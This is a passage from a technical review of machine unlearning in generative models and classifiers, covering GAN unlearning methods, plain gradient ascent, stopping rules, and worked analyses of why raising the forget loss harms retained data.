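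With a DCGAN on MNIST, the share of strongly slanted digits fell from 10.9 to 1.25 per cent. With StyleGAN on FFHQ, the share of faces with glasses fell from 6.2 to 0.2 per cent, while the FID rose from 20.9 to 23.9. On MNIST and CelebA, the shares came close to those of a comparison model, which produced 1.31 per cent slanted digits. But the paper describes this model inconsistently, as trained from scratch without the feature in the main text and as starting from the original model in the appendix.

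Moon and colleagues ran two more tests that most papers on GANs leave out. In the first, they asked 13 people to compare faces before and after the removal of glasses, and in 55 per cent of cases they saw other features change as well. Faces with glasses in FFHQ tend to be older, so the direction for glasses also captured age. In the second, on a set of celebrity faces called CelebA-HQ, the researchers searched near each random code for one that would bring back an unlearned fringe. This raised the share of faces with a fringe from 0.96 to 5.54 per cent, higher than the original model's 3.54 per cent without a search. The generator could evidently still draw fringes, so the method had suppressed rather than removed them.

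*Adapt then Unlearn* (Tiwary, Guha and colleagues, 2023) changes the generator's parameters instead of its codes. The method first fine-tunes copies of the GAN on unwanted generated images until the copies produce little else. It then trains the original GAN on the wanted images, with a penalty for being close to the copies' parameters. If d is the distance to a copy, the penalty is −d², 1/d² or exp(−αd²). Minimising −d² has no end point, much like gradient ascent, while the gradients of the other two approach zero as d grows. But minimising any of the three increases a distance between parameters, not the loss on any image.

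The exponential penalty usually did best. On a StyleGAN2 trained on MNIST, it reduced the number of generated 1s by 99.3 per cent, and the FID rose from 5.4 to 9.65. The −d² term did almost as well, with a reduction of 97.9 per cent and an FID of 9.69. An unbounded term such as −d² therefore does not have to ruin a GAN if it is combined with ordinary training on wanted images, at least over a run of this length.

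One of the baselines, called extrapolation, has no such protection and is the closest to plain ascent in these experiments. It moves the original parameters in a straight line away from the copies' parameters. This removed 95.1 per cent of the 1s but raised the FID to 41.4. On AFHQ, a set of 512 × 512 animal faces, it removed 90.6 per cent of the cats and raised the FID from 8.1 to 45.9. When the unwanted feature was a fringe, extrapolation also removed features associated with women, who have fringes more often in the data set of human faces.

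Tiwary and colleagues also tested training only on wanted images, without any penalty. This reduced the number of faces with hats by 84.7 per cent, and adding the exponential penalty increased the reduction to 94.4 per cent. So most of the effect came from continued adversarial training, as expected from how a discriminator treats a class with no real examples. Unlearning with the penalty can also suppress a feature more than retraining does. A GAN retrained without eyeglasses produced 58.6 per cent fewer faces with eyeglasses than the original, compared with 93.6 per cent fewer after unlearning.

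They compared their method with cascaded unlearning and redaction on a DCGAN trained on MNIST. For the digits 1, 4 and 8, cascaded unlearning removed 95.5 to 97.3 per cent of the unwanted images, redaction 96.5 to 98.1 per cent, and their method 98.7 to 99.2 per cent. The FIDs were also close, between 9.7 and 13.1. Because every method removed at least 95 per cent of the unwanted images, this task does little to show which method is better.

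| Method | Does a loss on the unwanted images go up? | GANs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Chaudhuri | yes, the discriminator's −log D(x), but only to a set target | DCGAN | MNIST, CIFAR-10, STL-10, CelebA |
| Sun and colleagues | yes, in the discriminator, but only to a set target | StyleGAN2 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, FFHQ |
| Moon and colleagues | no | DCGAN, Progressive GAN, StyleGAN | MNIST, CelebA, FFHQ |
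| Tiwary and colleagues | no, the penalty acts on parameters | StyleGAN2, DCGAN | MNIST, AFHQ, CelebA-HQ |

### Few tests of plain ascent

None of these four papers reverses the discriminator's real term, even as a baseline, and neither does newer work on GANs. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removes up to 200 people from EG3D, a GAN that renders faces from different angles. Its only baseline is GUIDE, an earlier method that redirects an unwanted face to a fixed replacement. In *SUGAR*, a separate network assigns each person a different replacement. Training this network does raise one loss, which measures how much the replacement differs from the original face, but the generator itself learns by ordinary descent toward the replacement.

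In *LEGATO*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also worked on EG3D. They froze the original generator and trained small added modules to turn one person's face into another's. They compared this with GUIDE and four other methods, but not with plain ascent. When the unwanted faces came from FFHQ, the FID against real images rose by 1.05 with their method and by 2.73 with GUIDE.

The reversed term may therefore be as unstable as its gradient suggests, but these experiments do not test it. Plain ascent is easier to set up on other generators that can produce an image in a single pass than it is on GANs. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) includes it as a baseline for two of them, MeanFlow and the Consistency Trajectory Model. Both have a training loss for each image, so the baseline maximises that loss over all the training images of the forgotten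 class. The models it is applied to include some trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels.

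## Running plain gradient ascent and deciding when to stop

A developer who has the code that trained a VAE or a diffusion model can run plain gradient ascent by changing one sign in it. The procedure goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch of images from the forget set.
2. Compute the model's average loss on the batch and the gradient of that loss.
3. Multiply the gradient by the step size and add it to the parameters.
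4. Check the model, for example by generating some images and classifying them.
5. Stop, or go back and draw a new batch.

The pseudocode in Mandal and Gottwald only takes a batch, computes the gradient and applies the update, repeating this for a preset number of steps. The developer has to add the check and the criterion for stopping.

### The ten numbers again

In the example with nine 0s and one 10, the trained model has θ = 1 and the retrained model has θ = 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient on the forgotten point is θ − 10, so an ascent step of size 0.1 moves θ to θ + 0.1 × (θ − 10). The first step gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the second gives 0.1 − 0.99 = −0.89, so the second step takes θ past the retrained value.

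| Steps taken | θ | Loss on the forgotten 10 | Average loss on the nine 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 49.0 | 0.005 |
| 2 | −0.89 | 59.3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −1.98 | 71.8 | 1.96 |
| 10 | −13.3 | 272 | 89 |
| 20 | −50.5 | 1,833 | 1,278 |

The loss on the forgotten point rises by more at each step. Perfect unlearning would leave it at 50, but nothing in the objective identifies that value. The slope there is −10, slightly steeper than the −9 at the start, so gradient ascent continues past it. The model is closest to the retrained one after one step. After two steps it is still slightly closer than the original model was, and from the third step on it is further away.

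A smaller step size gives the developer more chances to stop in time, but the developer still has to know which step is the right one. With a step size of 0.01, θ is closest to zero after 11 steps and remains closer to zero than the original for 20 steps. With a step size of 0.001, it is closest after 105 steps and remains closer than the original for 200.

In this example, one can calculate the right step size. Deleting a number x from a set of n numbers changes their mean from θ to θ + (θ − x)/(n − 1), which is exactly one ascent step of size 1/(n − 1). Here, a single step of size 1/9 takes θ from 1 to 0. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves a looser result of this kind for linear models and small two-layer networks. Under certain assumptions, one ascent step of a carefully chosen size produces a model that nearly satisfies the optimality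 conditions for the retain set. This supports taking one carefully sized step, not a long run of steps. VAEs and diffusion models have no such simple formula, because the right step depends on how the loss on the retained data curves in every direction.

### Two experiments on VAEs

Bae and colleagues ran plain ascent on their VAE for the digits 1, 3 and 8 as a baseline for their own method, which removes the part of each ascent step that conflicts with the retained data. They did three runs, each making one pass through the 1s using Adam, a common optimiser, with a step size of 0.0005. Each run took about one second, compared with 219 seconds for the original training.

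The forget ratio fell from 0.343 to 0.264 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.141 across runs. The drop of 0.079 is well within that noise, so the experiment does not show that ascent made the model forget anything. The evidence that ascent damaged the model is somewhat stronger, since the FID rose from 0.030 to 0.127, with a standard deviation of 0.059.

On CelebA, Bae and colleagues tried to make the model forget male faces. They cut the step size to 0.00001, but the model still ended up generating noisy images. Oddly, the FID rose only from 29.8 to 30.9. Either the FID was bad at detecting this kind of degradation or something was wrong with how they computed it. In both cases, a developer who relied on that number would have missed the collapse.

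Mandal and Gottwald, who first posted their paper in June 2025, used a VAE with about 0.6 million parameters and a code of two numbers, trained on all ten digits. They ran Adam with a step size of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, for 530 steps, and repeated the experiment ten times. They counted the 1s as forgotten once the forget ratio fell below 2 per cent. Plain ascent reached this threshold in 0.024 seconds on average, or about five steps at 5.1 milliseconds each. Five batches contain 640 images, so it had used less than a tenth of the 1s in MNIST by then.

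The model also lost the ability to generate the other digits. The FID rose from 20.7 to 612.3, and samples from a model after 49 steps show no intact digits. Mandal and Gottwald write that the model retained only the "complement" of the 1s, which probably means their negative image. That would match the anomaly detector of Lee and colleagues, which also learned to output digits with inverted pixels.

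It is unclear whether the model was still usable when the 1s disappeared at the fifth step, because Mandal and Gottwald report no FID for that step and the forget ratio alone is not enough to tell. Their experiment shows that plain ascent ruins this VAE if it runs for 49 steps, but not that every stopping point would have been bad.

Their CelebA model had 8.7 million parameters and a code of 512 numbers, and the forget set was again the male faces. With the same step size, plain ascent became numerically unstable and the model generated white images. The FID was "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation.

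The FIDs in the two papers are on different scales, and for MNIST, Mandal and Gottwald took the features from their own digit classifier instead of Inception. We therefore cannot tell from the 0.127 and the 612.3 which VAE degraded more.

Ascent did damage in both studies, but it removed the 1s at different speeds. In one, five steps were enough, while in the other the model still generated most of its 1s after a full pass through the training images of 1s. Mandal and Gottwald used twice the step size and raised the whole VAE loss, including the KL term that Bae and colleagues left out. The two classifiers may also have sorted damaged images differently. Neither paper tests whether any of this explains the difference in speed.

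### Step size, steps, batches and optimiser

The effect of gradient ascent depends mostly on the product of step size and number of steps. In the ten-number example, θ reaches the retrained value when this product is roughly 0.11, whether ascent takes one large step or a hundred small ones.

Both VAE studies used the same step size for plain ascent as for the methods they compared it with. Bae and colleagues did this to make the comparison fair, but the step size was therefore not tuned for ascent, and a smaller one might have done less harm. Mandal and Gottwald compared step sizes for the projected form of ascent that Bae and colleagues propose. A step size of 0.001 ruined the MNIST model within 53 steps. With 0.00001, the model still generated digits after 530 steps, but they looked noticeably different from the original model's. Plain ascent lacks the projected form's protection, so there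 is little reason to expect it to do better at the same settings.

The broadest search over settings was on classifiers. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, ran plain ascent on CIFAR-10 models with many combinations of step size and duration. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. When the forget set consisted of particularly influential images, no setting produced any sign of unlearning. When it was just ten random images, ascent came close to retraining without breaking the model, but only with the right step size and stopping time.

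Batch size matters partly because it sets the number of steps in a pass. With batches of 128, one pass through the 1s in MNIST takes 53 steps. Batches of 64 would double that, and at the same step size the model would move about twice as far. Smaller batches also give noisier gradients. Neither VAE study varied the batch size, but there is related evidence from language models, where *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks* (Jang et al., 2023) found that unlearning passages of text in sequence worked better than unlearning them all at once.

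The optimiser determines how the gradient becomes a step. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step is proportional to the gradient, which is why ascent speeds up. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the optimiser, shows that multiplying every gradient by the same factor leaves the steps unchanged, and that a parameter moves by at most about the step size at each update. In the ten-number example, Adam with a step size of 0.1 would take about ten steps to get from 1 to 0, and after 20 steps it would be near −1 instead of −50.

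This makes ascent more predictable, but not safe. Near the end of ordinary training, gradients point in different directions from batch to batch, so their average is small and Adam's steps shrink. Ascent on a single digit is likely to produce gradients that keep pointing the same way, which would keep the steps near full length. Small changes can also have a large effect when every parameter changes at once. Five steps of 0.001 move each parameter by about 0.005 at most, and that was enough to get rid of the 1s in Mandal and Gottwald's VAE.

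Experiments on classifiers suggest that Adam has drawbacks too. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used Adam to unlearn CIFAR-100 images from a vision transformer, and found that Adam needed a much smaller step size than SGD and was more sensitive to the exact choice. *DualOptim* (2025) studied a method that combines forgetting with training on retained data. Gradient sizes varied widely during unlearning with SGD. Adam gave steadier results across different forget sets, but its unlearned models were further from retrained ones on a test of whether an attacker could identify the training data.

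### Signs that a model is collapsing

The level of the loss on the forget set can be a warning, but a rise alone is not, since gradient ascent is meant to raise it. Mandal and Gottwald's MNIST model uses a log-probability loss for each pixel, so a decoder that outputs mid-grey everywhere has a reconstruction loss of 784 × ln 2, or about 543, on any digit. Once the loss on the 1s passes 543, the decoder reconstructs them worse than a plain grey square would, and a model that had simply never seen a 1 should do better than that.

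Generating images from the same random codes at every check also helps. Codes that gave 3s and 8s before unlearning should still give recognisable 3s and 8s. If those images become unrecognisable while the forget ratio drops, the model is collapsing. This check is fast for a VAE, which decodes each image in one pass, and slower for a diffusion model, which needs many passes.

Plain ascent can damage a model suddenly. In *Towards Efficient Machine Unlearning with Data Augmentation*, Choi, Choi and colleagues ran it on face classifiers, and in the run they plot, test accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps. On an age-guessing task, accuracy after ascent was 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the original model and 49 per cent for the retrained one. Yet the unlearning looked successful when judged only by an attack that tried to tell forgotten faces from unseen ones by their loss,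 because the attack did almost equally badly against the unlearned and retrained models.

Zhang and colleagues found that plain ascent made language models match the retrained model better only briefly before the match worsened again, while the models' general usefulness quickly fell to zero. A developer therefore has to check often. In Mandal and Gottwald's MNIST experiment, a check after each full pass would first have come at step 53, when the digits were already gone.

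*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) reports a similar jump but concludes that the exact stopping threshold matters little. It unlearns speech data with a form of ascent that avoids directions important to retained examples, and it stops when the word error rate on the forget set reaches 75 per cent. The error rate stays fairly level for the first passes and then jumps, often from below 60 to above 80 per cent within one pass. The conclusion holds for someone who saves the model once per pass, because nearby thresholds then select the same saved model. But saving once per pass also leaves no model from the middle of the jump, where the best one might be.

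### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of passes. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes that developers typically limit ascent to a few passes to keep the model from collapsing. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses two passes of ascent, followed by ordinary training on the retain set, for both CIFAR-100 images and a Shakespeare text. But the ascent step size was 0.001 for the images and 0.05 for the text, so two passes were not equivalent across the two experiments. A fixed number of passes works only if similar runs have already shown how far the model will move, and *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) notes that there is no set heuristic for the number of updates.

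For class forgetting, the developer can stop once the forget ratio, the share of generated images that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class, falls to the level expected of a model retrained without that class. Mandal and Gottwald estimate this level from the classifier's error rate, which gives targets of 2 per cent on MNIST and CelebA and 18 per cent on ImageNet. These targets are probably too lenient. Suppose the forgotten class is the digit 1. If the classifier is wrong 2 per cent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will label only about 0.2 per cent of the other digits as 1s. A generator could then meet the 2 per cent target while still drawing some 1s.

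The number of generated images also matters. With 128 images and a true forget ratio of 2 per cent, the measured ratio has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so a single check can easily trigger the rule too early or too late. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) allows for such noise when it sets a target for a language model. Guessing on four-choice questions gives 25 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points over about 184 questions. The threshold is set three standard deviations above chance, at just under 35 per cent. Like the forget ratio, this test needs to be paired with a check that the model has kept what it should.

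The developer can measure the original model's loss on images it never trained on, and stop when the loss on the forget set reaches the same level. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, the retrained model should treat it like any other data it has never seen. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a version of this for accuracy. For n forgotten examples, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its true test accuracy by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 examples and a difference of 5 percentage points, this bound is about 1.3 per cent. The developer needs to have held-out images, and the forget set must be small enough that retraining without it would barely change the loss on them.

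The rule fails when the forget set is a whole class. The original VAE has a low loss on unseen 1s because it learned from thousands of other 1s, so the run would stop almost immediately. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) avoid this by setting the target at the end of the run. Their method, SCRUB, pushes a classifier's outputs on the forget set away from those of the original model while it keeps training on the retain set. They save a copy of the model after each pass and continue until the error on the forget set is high. They then measure the final model's error on unseen examples of the same kind, and go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. They want an error that is "just high enough", because an unusually high one can reveal which examples the developer deleted.

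This works only if the final model still performs well. SCRUB trains on the retain set to preserve performance, but plain ascent has no such step. If the VAE has collapsed by the end of the run, its loss on unseen 1s doesn't indicate how a retrained model would perform.

*To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) considers a rule for language models that stops ascent when the average memorisation of the forget set matches the average for 10,000 unseen sequences. The forget set may meet this threshold on average while some passages are still strongly memorised and others are far below it. The paper instead applies ascent only to the passages above the threshold, and identifies them again after each pass.

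In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev and colleagues (2024) call the underlying difficulty the "missing targets problem". Each forgotten example should end up with the loss it would have under the retrained model, which the developer doesn't have. For some examples the loss should hardly rise at all, because the retained data contain others like them. When Georgiev and colleagues ran SCRUB on CIFAR-10, different images reached their proper values at different times and then overshot, so no single stopping time was right for all of them. Plain ascent constrains the model less than SCRUB does, so it is unlikely to be easier to time.

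**A limit on the retain loss.** The developer can also stop when the model gets worse on the data it should keep. This works in the ten-number example because the loss on the nine 0s is lowest at θ = 0, where the run should end. But that model has one parameter and cannot fit all ten points. A large network may fit both the forget set and the retain set almost perfectly, so its retain loss starts near its minimum and may have little room to fall. The retain loss then measures the damage but not whether the model has forgotten anything. The developer also needs some retained data and must decide how much damage is acceptable.

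Some stopping rules use both the forget set and the retain set. SCRUB stops when the error on the forget set has risen but the error on the retain set has not. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses gradients instead. In a simplified version of its rule, unlearning ends once the part of the forget gradient perpendicular to the retain gradient is shorter than a set limit. At that point, most of what would still raise the loss on the forget set would also raise it on the retain set. The developer has to set the limit beforehand and compute both gradients during the run.

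The developer should choose the stopping rule before looking at the final results. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues warn that if the forget set is small and the developer tries enough combinations of settings, some run of plain ascent will look successful by chance. *H2DF* (2026), which gives each forgotten example its own target range for the loss, shows one way to avoid this. It sets aside 200 forget examples and picks the saved model for which the share of those examples with a loss still below their range is closest to half. The paper fixed this rule before the full evaluation and describes it as a practical heuristic, not an optimal one.

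## Why raising the loss on some data harms the rest

An ascent step changes the parameters that affect the forget set, and most of those parameters also affect the retain set. In a VAE trained on handwritten digits, for example, the decoder weights that produce the vertical stroke of a 1 also help to produce 4s, 7s and 9s, so a change that spoils one digit tends to spoil others.

### One step and two gradients

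For a small step, a short formula gives the size of the harm. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient on the retain set. An ascent step adds step size × g_f to the parameters, and the loss on the retain set responds as follows:

change in retain loss ≈ step size × (g_r · g_f)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Ascent on the forget set also raises the loss on the retain set if this product is positive, and lowers it if the product is negative.

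In the ten-number example, with half the squared error as the loss, the trained model has θ = 1, g_f = −9 and g_r = 1, where g_r is averaged over the nine 0s. The inner product is −9, so a step of size 0.01 should lower the retain loss by 0.09, and the measured drop is 0.086. After two of the larger steps in the earlier table, θ is −0.89, the inner product is about +9.7, and every further step raises the retain loss. The inner product changes sign at θ = 0, which is where the run should stop.

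When a model is fully trained, gradient ascent on the forget set always begins by lowering the loss on the retain set, because the gradients on the two sets are opposite. But a large network that fits nearly all of its training data has gradients close to zero on both sets, so this early benefit may be too small to matter. Once ascent has moved the model, similar examples tend to have similar gradients, so raising the loss on one tends to raise it on the other. *How Hard Can It Be?* therefore uses the inner product of the two sets' gradients to measure how hard a forget set is to unlearn. If the two sets were identical, any rise in one loss would be an equal rise in the other.

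The same paper works out when harm is unavoidable. Suppose each step has a maximum length, and the developer wants at least a fraction q of the largest rise in the forget loss possible within that length. To first order, every step that achieves this raises the retain loss if the cosine of the angle between the forget and retain gradients is above √(1 − q²). For q = 0.5 the threshold is 0.87, so a developer who accepts half the maximum rise can usually avoid the harm. Plain ascent takes the step with the maximum rise, so q = 1 and the threshold is zero. Any positive cosine then raises the retain loss, as *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) also finds. Projection methods avoid this by using only the part of the forget gradient that is perpendicular to the retain gradients, which *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) shows to be harmless to first order.

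This analysis covers only a single small step and the average loss on the retained data. A step that leaves that average unchanged can still greatly increase the loss on a few retained examples if it slightly reduces the loss on the others.

### Randomly chosen forget sets

People who ask a company to delete their data may be scattered more or less at random through the training set. If so, the retrained model's accuracy on their examples should be close to its accuracy on a test set. Lemma 1 of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, which one of the stopping rules above uses, bounds the difference. For 1,000 forgotten examples, the probability that the two accuracies differ by 5 percentage points or more is at most about 1.3 per cent.

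The proof treats each answer on the forget set as an independent 0 or 1 whose mean is the test accuracy. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded numbers differs from its mean by a given amount. With 100 examples, the bound for the same gap is above 1, so it is uninformative.

A retrained classifier that gets 90 per cent of test images right should also get between 85 and 95 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen forget images right. If gradient ascent has lowered a model's accuracy on those images to 50 per cent, the model almost certainly does not match a retrained one, even if it seems to have forgotten the images thoroughly.

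The lemma does not support the stronger conclusion that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues draw, that nobody can unlearn a random forget set without degrading the model. It applies to a model trained independently of the forget set, whereas ascent uses the forget set and could in principle produce a model that fails on those images and few others. Retraining is a counterexample to their conclusion. An overfitted classifier may get every forget image right before retraining and 90 per cent right afterwards, with almost no change in test accuracy. Ascent should raise the loss on a random forget set, but only by about as much as the gap between training and test performance.

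### A combined objective that points the wrong way

Many methods add a term for the retain set, minimising the loss on the retain set minus a weight times the loss on the forget set. This is the retain-minus-forget objective (GradDiff in the literature). Even with the retain term, training can move the model away from the retrained one. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues describe a case in which the minimum of this objective lies on the opposite side of the original model from the retrained one.

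Their model is a form of logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The examples fall into groups, and each group depends on a single weight w of its own. The loss on every example in the group is e^(−w). If the group makes up a share s of the training data, the best weight satisfies

w × e^w = s/λ

so a larger share gives a larger weight.

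For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and the forget set contains 100 of the 1,000 training examples. One group has 105 examples, 5 of them in the forget set. The retain-minus-forget objective here subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set, so the group's share of the forget set reduces its weight in the objective.

| Model | Effective share s | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
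| Original | 105/1,000 = 0.105 | 0.585 |
| Retrained | 100/900 = 0.111 | 0.606 |
| Retain-minus-forget | 100/900 − 5/100 = 0.061 | 0.407 |

The group loses about 5 per cent of its examples while the data set as a whole loses 10 per cent, so its share grows and retraining raises its weight. The retain-minus-forget objective lowers the weight from the first step, so stopping early does not help, and the developer would do better to leave this weight unchanged. The same happens when a group's ratio of forgotten to retained examples lies between two limits. In this example the limits are about 0.010 and 0.111, and the group's ratio is 0.05.

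The retrained weight rises only because the penalty stays the same while the loss is an average over fewer examples. Dividing both losses by 1,000 throughout would make retraining lower the weight to 0.567, the same direction in which ascent pushes it. The first convention is realistic, since ordinary training usually keeps the penalty fixed against an average loss. But retraining moves the weight by only 0.02, while the objective moves it by 0.18 the other way. Most of the error comes from the strength of the forget term, in which each forgotten example counts as much as nine retained ones.

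Gradient ascent fails differently for groups that lose more than the average share of their data. Retraining and minimizing the retain-minus-forget objective both lower these groups' weights, but the objective's minimum is at a negative weight or doesn't exist. A run therefore starts in the right direction and then overshoots, so stopping early could help.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also study two kinds of examples that partly overlap, with all of one kind retained and all of the other forgotten. They have no exact solution for this case. Their numerical results show that the objective is harmful over a wide range of forget set sizes, and that the range depends on how much the two kinds overlap.

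### A mistake that further training may not repair

If ascent damages the model, the developer can try to repair it by training on the retain set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small example in which this may not work. It has 14 points at four locations on a line, and the classifier has two parameters, one multiplying the location x and the other x².

| Location | Label | Points | Points to forget |
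|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | positive | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | positive | 4 | 2 |

The original model classifies 13 points correctly and misclassifies the single negative point at 3. Retraining without two of the points at 4 leaves 12 points, and the same boundary is still the best, with 11 right and 1 wrong.

When the forget loss has a weight of 1, the two forgotten points at 4 exactly cancel the two retained points there, so location 4 contributes nothing to the objective. A different boundary, which treats both 3 and 4 as negative, then gets all ten remaining points right. On the full retain set, this boundary gets 10 right and 2 wrong, because it misclassifies the two retained points at 4.

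The new boundary is a local minimum of the loss, so every small change to it raises the loss, even though a better boundary exists elsewhere. Further training on the retain set can therefore leave the model stuck there. A different weight on the forget loss would fix this example, but a similar failure exists for any weight. For instance, if each forgotten point counts double, one forgotten point is enough to cancel the same two retained points.

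Mavrothalassitis and colleagues chose the locations and counts to produce the failure. The example proves that later training cannot always repair the damage, but not that repair often fails in a network with millions of parameters.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10

In the CIFAR-10 experiments mentioned earlier, most runs of plain ascent either barely changed the model or broke it. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran them on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, with nine forget sets. Three were random samples of 10, 100 and 500 images. They chose the other six, of the same sizes, using a matrix of how much each training image affects the model's predictions on the others. These sets contained the images that stood out most along the matrix's first or second principal component, its main patterns of influence.

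Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared models using KLoM (KL divergence of margins), a score that *Attribute-to-Delete* introduced. A classifier's margin on an image measures how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. For each image, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of margins from 100 unlearned models and the distribution from 100 retrained models. A score of zero means that the two distributions are the same. They reported the 95th percentile of the scores across images, separately for the forget set, the retain set and unseen images.

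KLoM detects collapse, which some privacy tests miss. A classifier that answers at random performs the same on forgotten and unseen images, so it passes any test that only compares those two. But it gets a bad KLoM score because retrained models do not answer at random. The drawback is that KLoM requires many models. With 20 or 50 per group, the scores for original and retrained models differed widely even on retained and unseen images, where they should be close. The distributions stabilized only after about 80 models per group.

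For each forget set, the researchers tried plain ascent with 35 combinations of step size and duration. They also tried 48 settings of a method that runs ascent on the forget set and then descent on the retain set. Most runs of the second method failed in the same two ways. Both methods succeeded less often as the forget set grew and as its images became more influential.

The combined method did best on a set from the second principal component. Some runs brought the model's behaviour on the forget set closer to that of a retrained model without breaking it, but they used about 25 per cent of the computation of retraining to unlearn 0.2 per cent of the training images. SCRUB, which also trains on the retain set, left the model close to the original in these tests.

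Mavrothalassitis and colleagues blame the failures on statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. The results fit this explanation but do not rule out others, since the experiments did not measure how strongly each forget set depended on the retained images. Larger sets are also harder to unlearn because their images need different stopping times, which would cause failures even without such dependence. The researchers do not determine which correlations do the most harm, but they suggest measuring the influence between the two sets directly and checking whether unlearning gets worse as that influence grows.

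### How far the combined objective lands from retraining

In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) calculate the difference between the outputs of the retrained model and those of a model that minimizes the retain-minus-forget objective. Their formula is exact for linear regression with squared error.

Let n be the number of training examples, ρ the weight on the forget loss and λ the strength of the penalty on large parameters. X_r and X_f are tables with one retained or forgotten example in each row. Zhao and colleagues divide both losses by the full n, and define

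H = X_rᵀX_r / n + λI

which describes how sharply the retain loss curves in each direction. Two further matrices follow:

- **Self-leverage**, K_ff = X_f H⁻¹ X_fᵀ, is large for forgotten examples that differ from the retained ones, because the retained data do little to fix the model's output on them.
- **Cross-leverage**, K_rf = X_r H⁻¹ X_fᵀ, measures how far a push on the forgotten examples shifts the outputs on the retained ones.

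If e is the retrained model's error on the forget set (its outputs minus the true values), the gap on the retain set is

gap = (ρ/n) K_rf (I − (ρ/n) K_ff)⁻¹ e

The gap on the forget set follows the same formula, with K_ff in place of the first K_rf. Self-leverage therefore controls how much the error grows, and cross-leverage controls how much of it reaches the retained data. The formula holds only if ρ/n times the largest eigenvalue of K_ff is below 1. As this product approaches 1, the inverse grows without limit, and above 1 the objective has no minimum.

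The ten-number example is a linear regression in which every input equals 1, and it needs no penalty, so λ = 0. Then H = 9/10, every entry of K_ff and K_rf is 10/9, and e = 0 − 10 = −10. With a weight of 1,

gap = (1/9) × (1 − 1/9)⁻¹ × (−10) = −1.25

Retraining gives θ = 0, and the objective's minimum is at θ = −1.25, which is farther from 0 than the original model's θ = 1.

| Weight ρ | θ at the minimum |
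|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.59 |
| 1 | −1.25 |
| 5 | −12.5 |
| 9 | no minimum |

With a weight below about 0.82, training ends closer to the retrained model than the original model was. At a weight of 9, the upward curve of the loss on the nine 0s exactly cancels the downward curve from the forgotten 10, and θ decreases without limit. A developer could choose this weight without noticing, because subtracting the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set gives the same weighting here.

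The minimum of the combined loss matches retraining exactly only when the forget term has a weight of zero, which means training on the retain set alone. Any other weight adds error at the minimum, unless the retrained model happens to fit the forget set perfectly. Developers still have a reason to use the forget term, because a large network that already fits the retain set gets almost no gradient from that set and would hardly change without the term. They also normally stop training long before the minimum.

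For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues approximate the formula by treating the network as linear near the retrained model. They trained a small network on 4,000 MNIST images and compared forgetting a whole digit with forgetting 200 random images. The retrained model's error on the forget set was 4.6 times as large for a whole digit as for random images, partly because each digit had about 400 images. The estimates of self-leverage and cross-leverage were only 1.6 and 1.3 times as large.

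They chose ρ so that the product in the stability condition was 0.3, which gave average weights of only about 0.001. After they unlearned a digit with the retain-minus-forget objective, the network's class scores differed from the retrained model's by a root mean square of 0.038 on the forgotten images and 0.031 on the retained ones. Any error the forget term introduced affected the retained digits almost as much as the forgotten ones.

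These small gaps are little evidence about the method, because the "retrained" model was the original model after 500 more steps on the retain set, and the unlearning run, with a weight of 0.001, does almost the same thing.

The approximation works only close to the retrained model. When unlearning began there and used a small weight, the predicted and actual gaps correlated at 0.72 to 0.98 on MNIST and on a small classifier for CIFAR-10 features, though the predicted sizes had relative errors of 25 to 84 per cent. But a real unlearning run starts from the original model. When Zhao and colleagues checked this on one MNIST model, the run settled at a different point, and the predicted gap barely correlated with the actual one. Leverage is therefore better suited to flagging risky forget sets than to predicting results, and Zhao and colleagues use it this way in their language-model tests.

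The formula is also of little use for plain ascent, which has no retain term to keep it near the retrained model. Only a penalty on large parameters limits plain ascent, so its end point depends on the forget set and not on the retained data. The correlations for plain ascent and a reweighted version of it ranged from −0.51 to 0.32.

### Where these arguments stop

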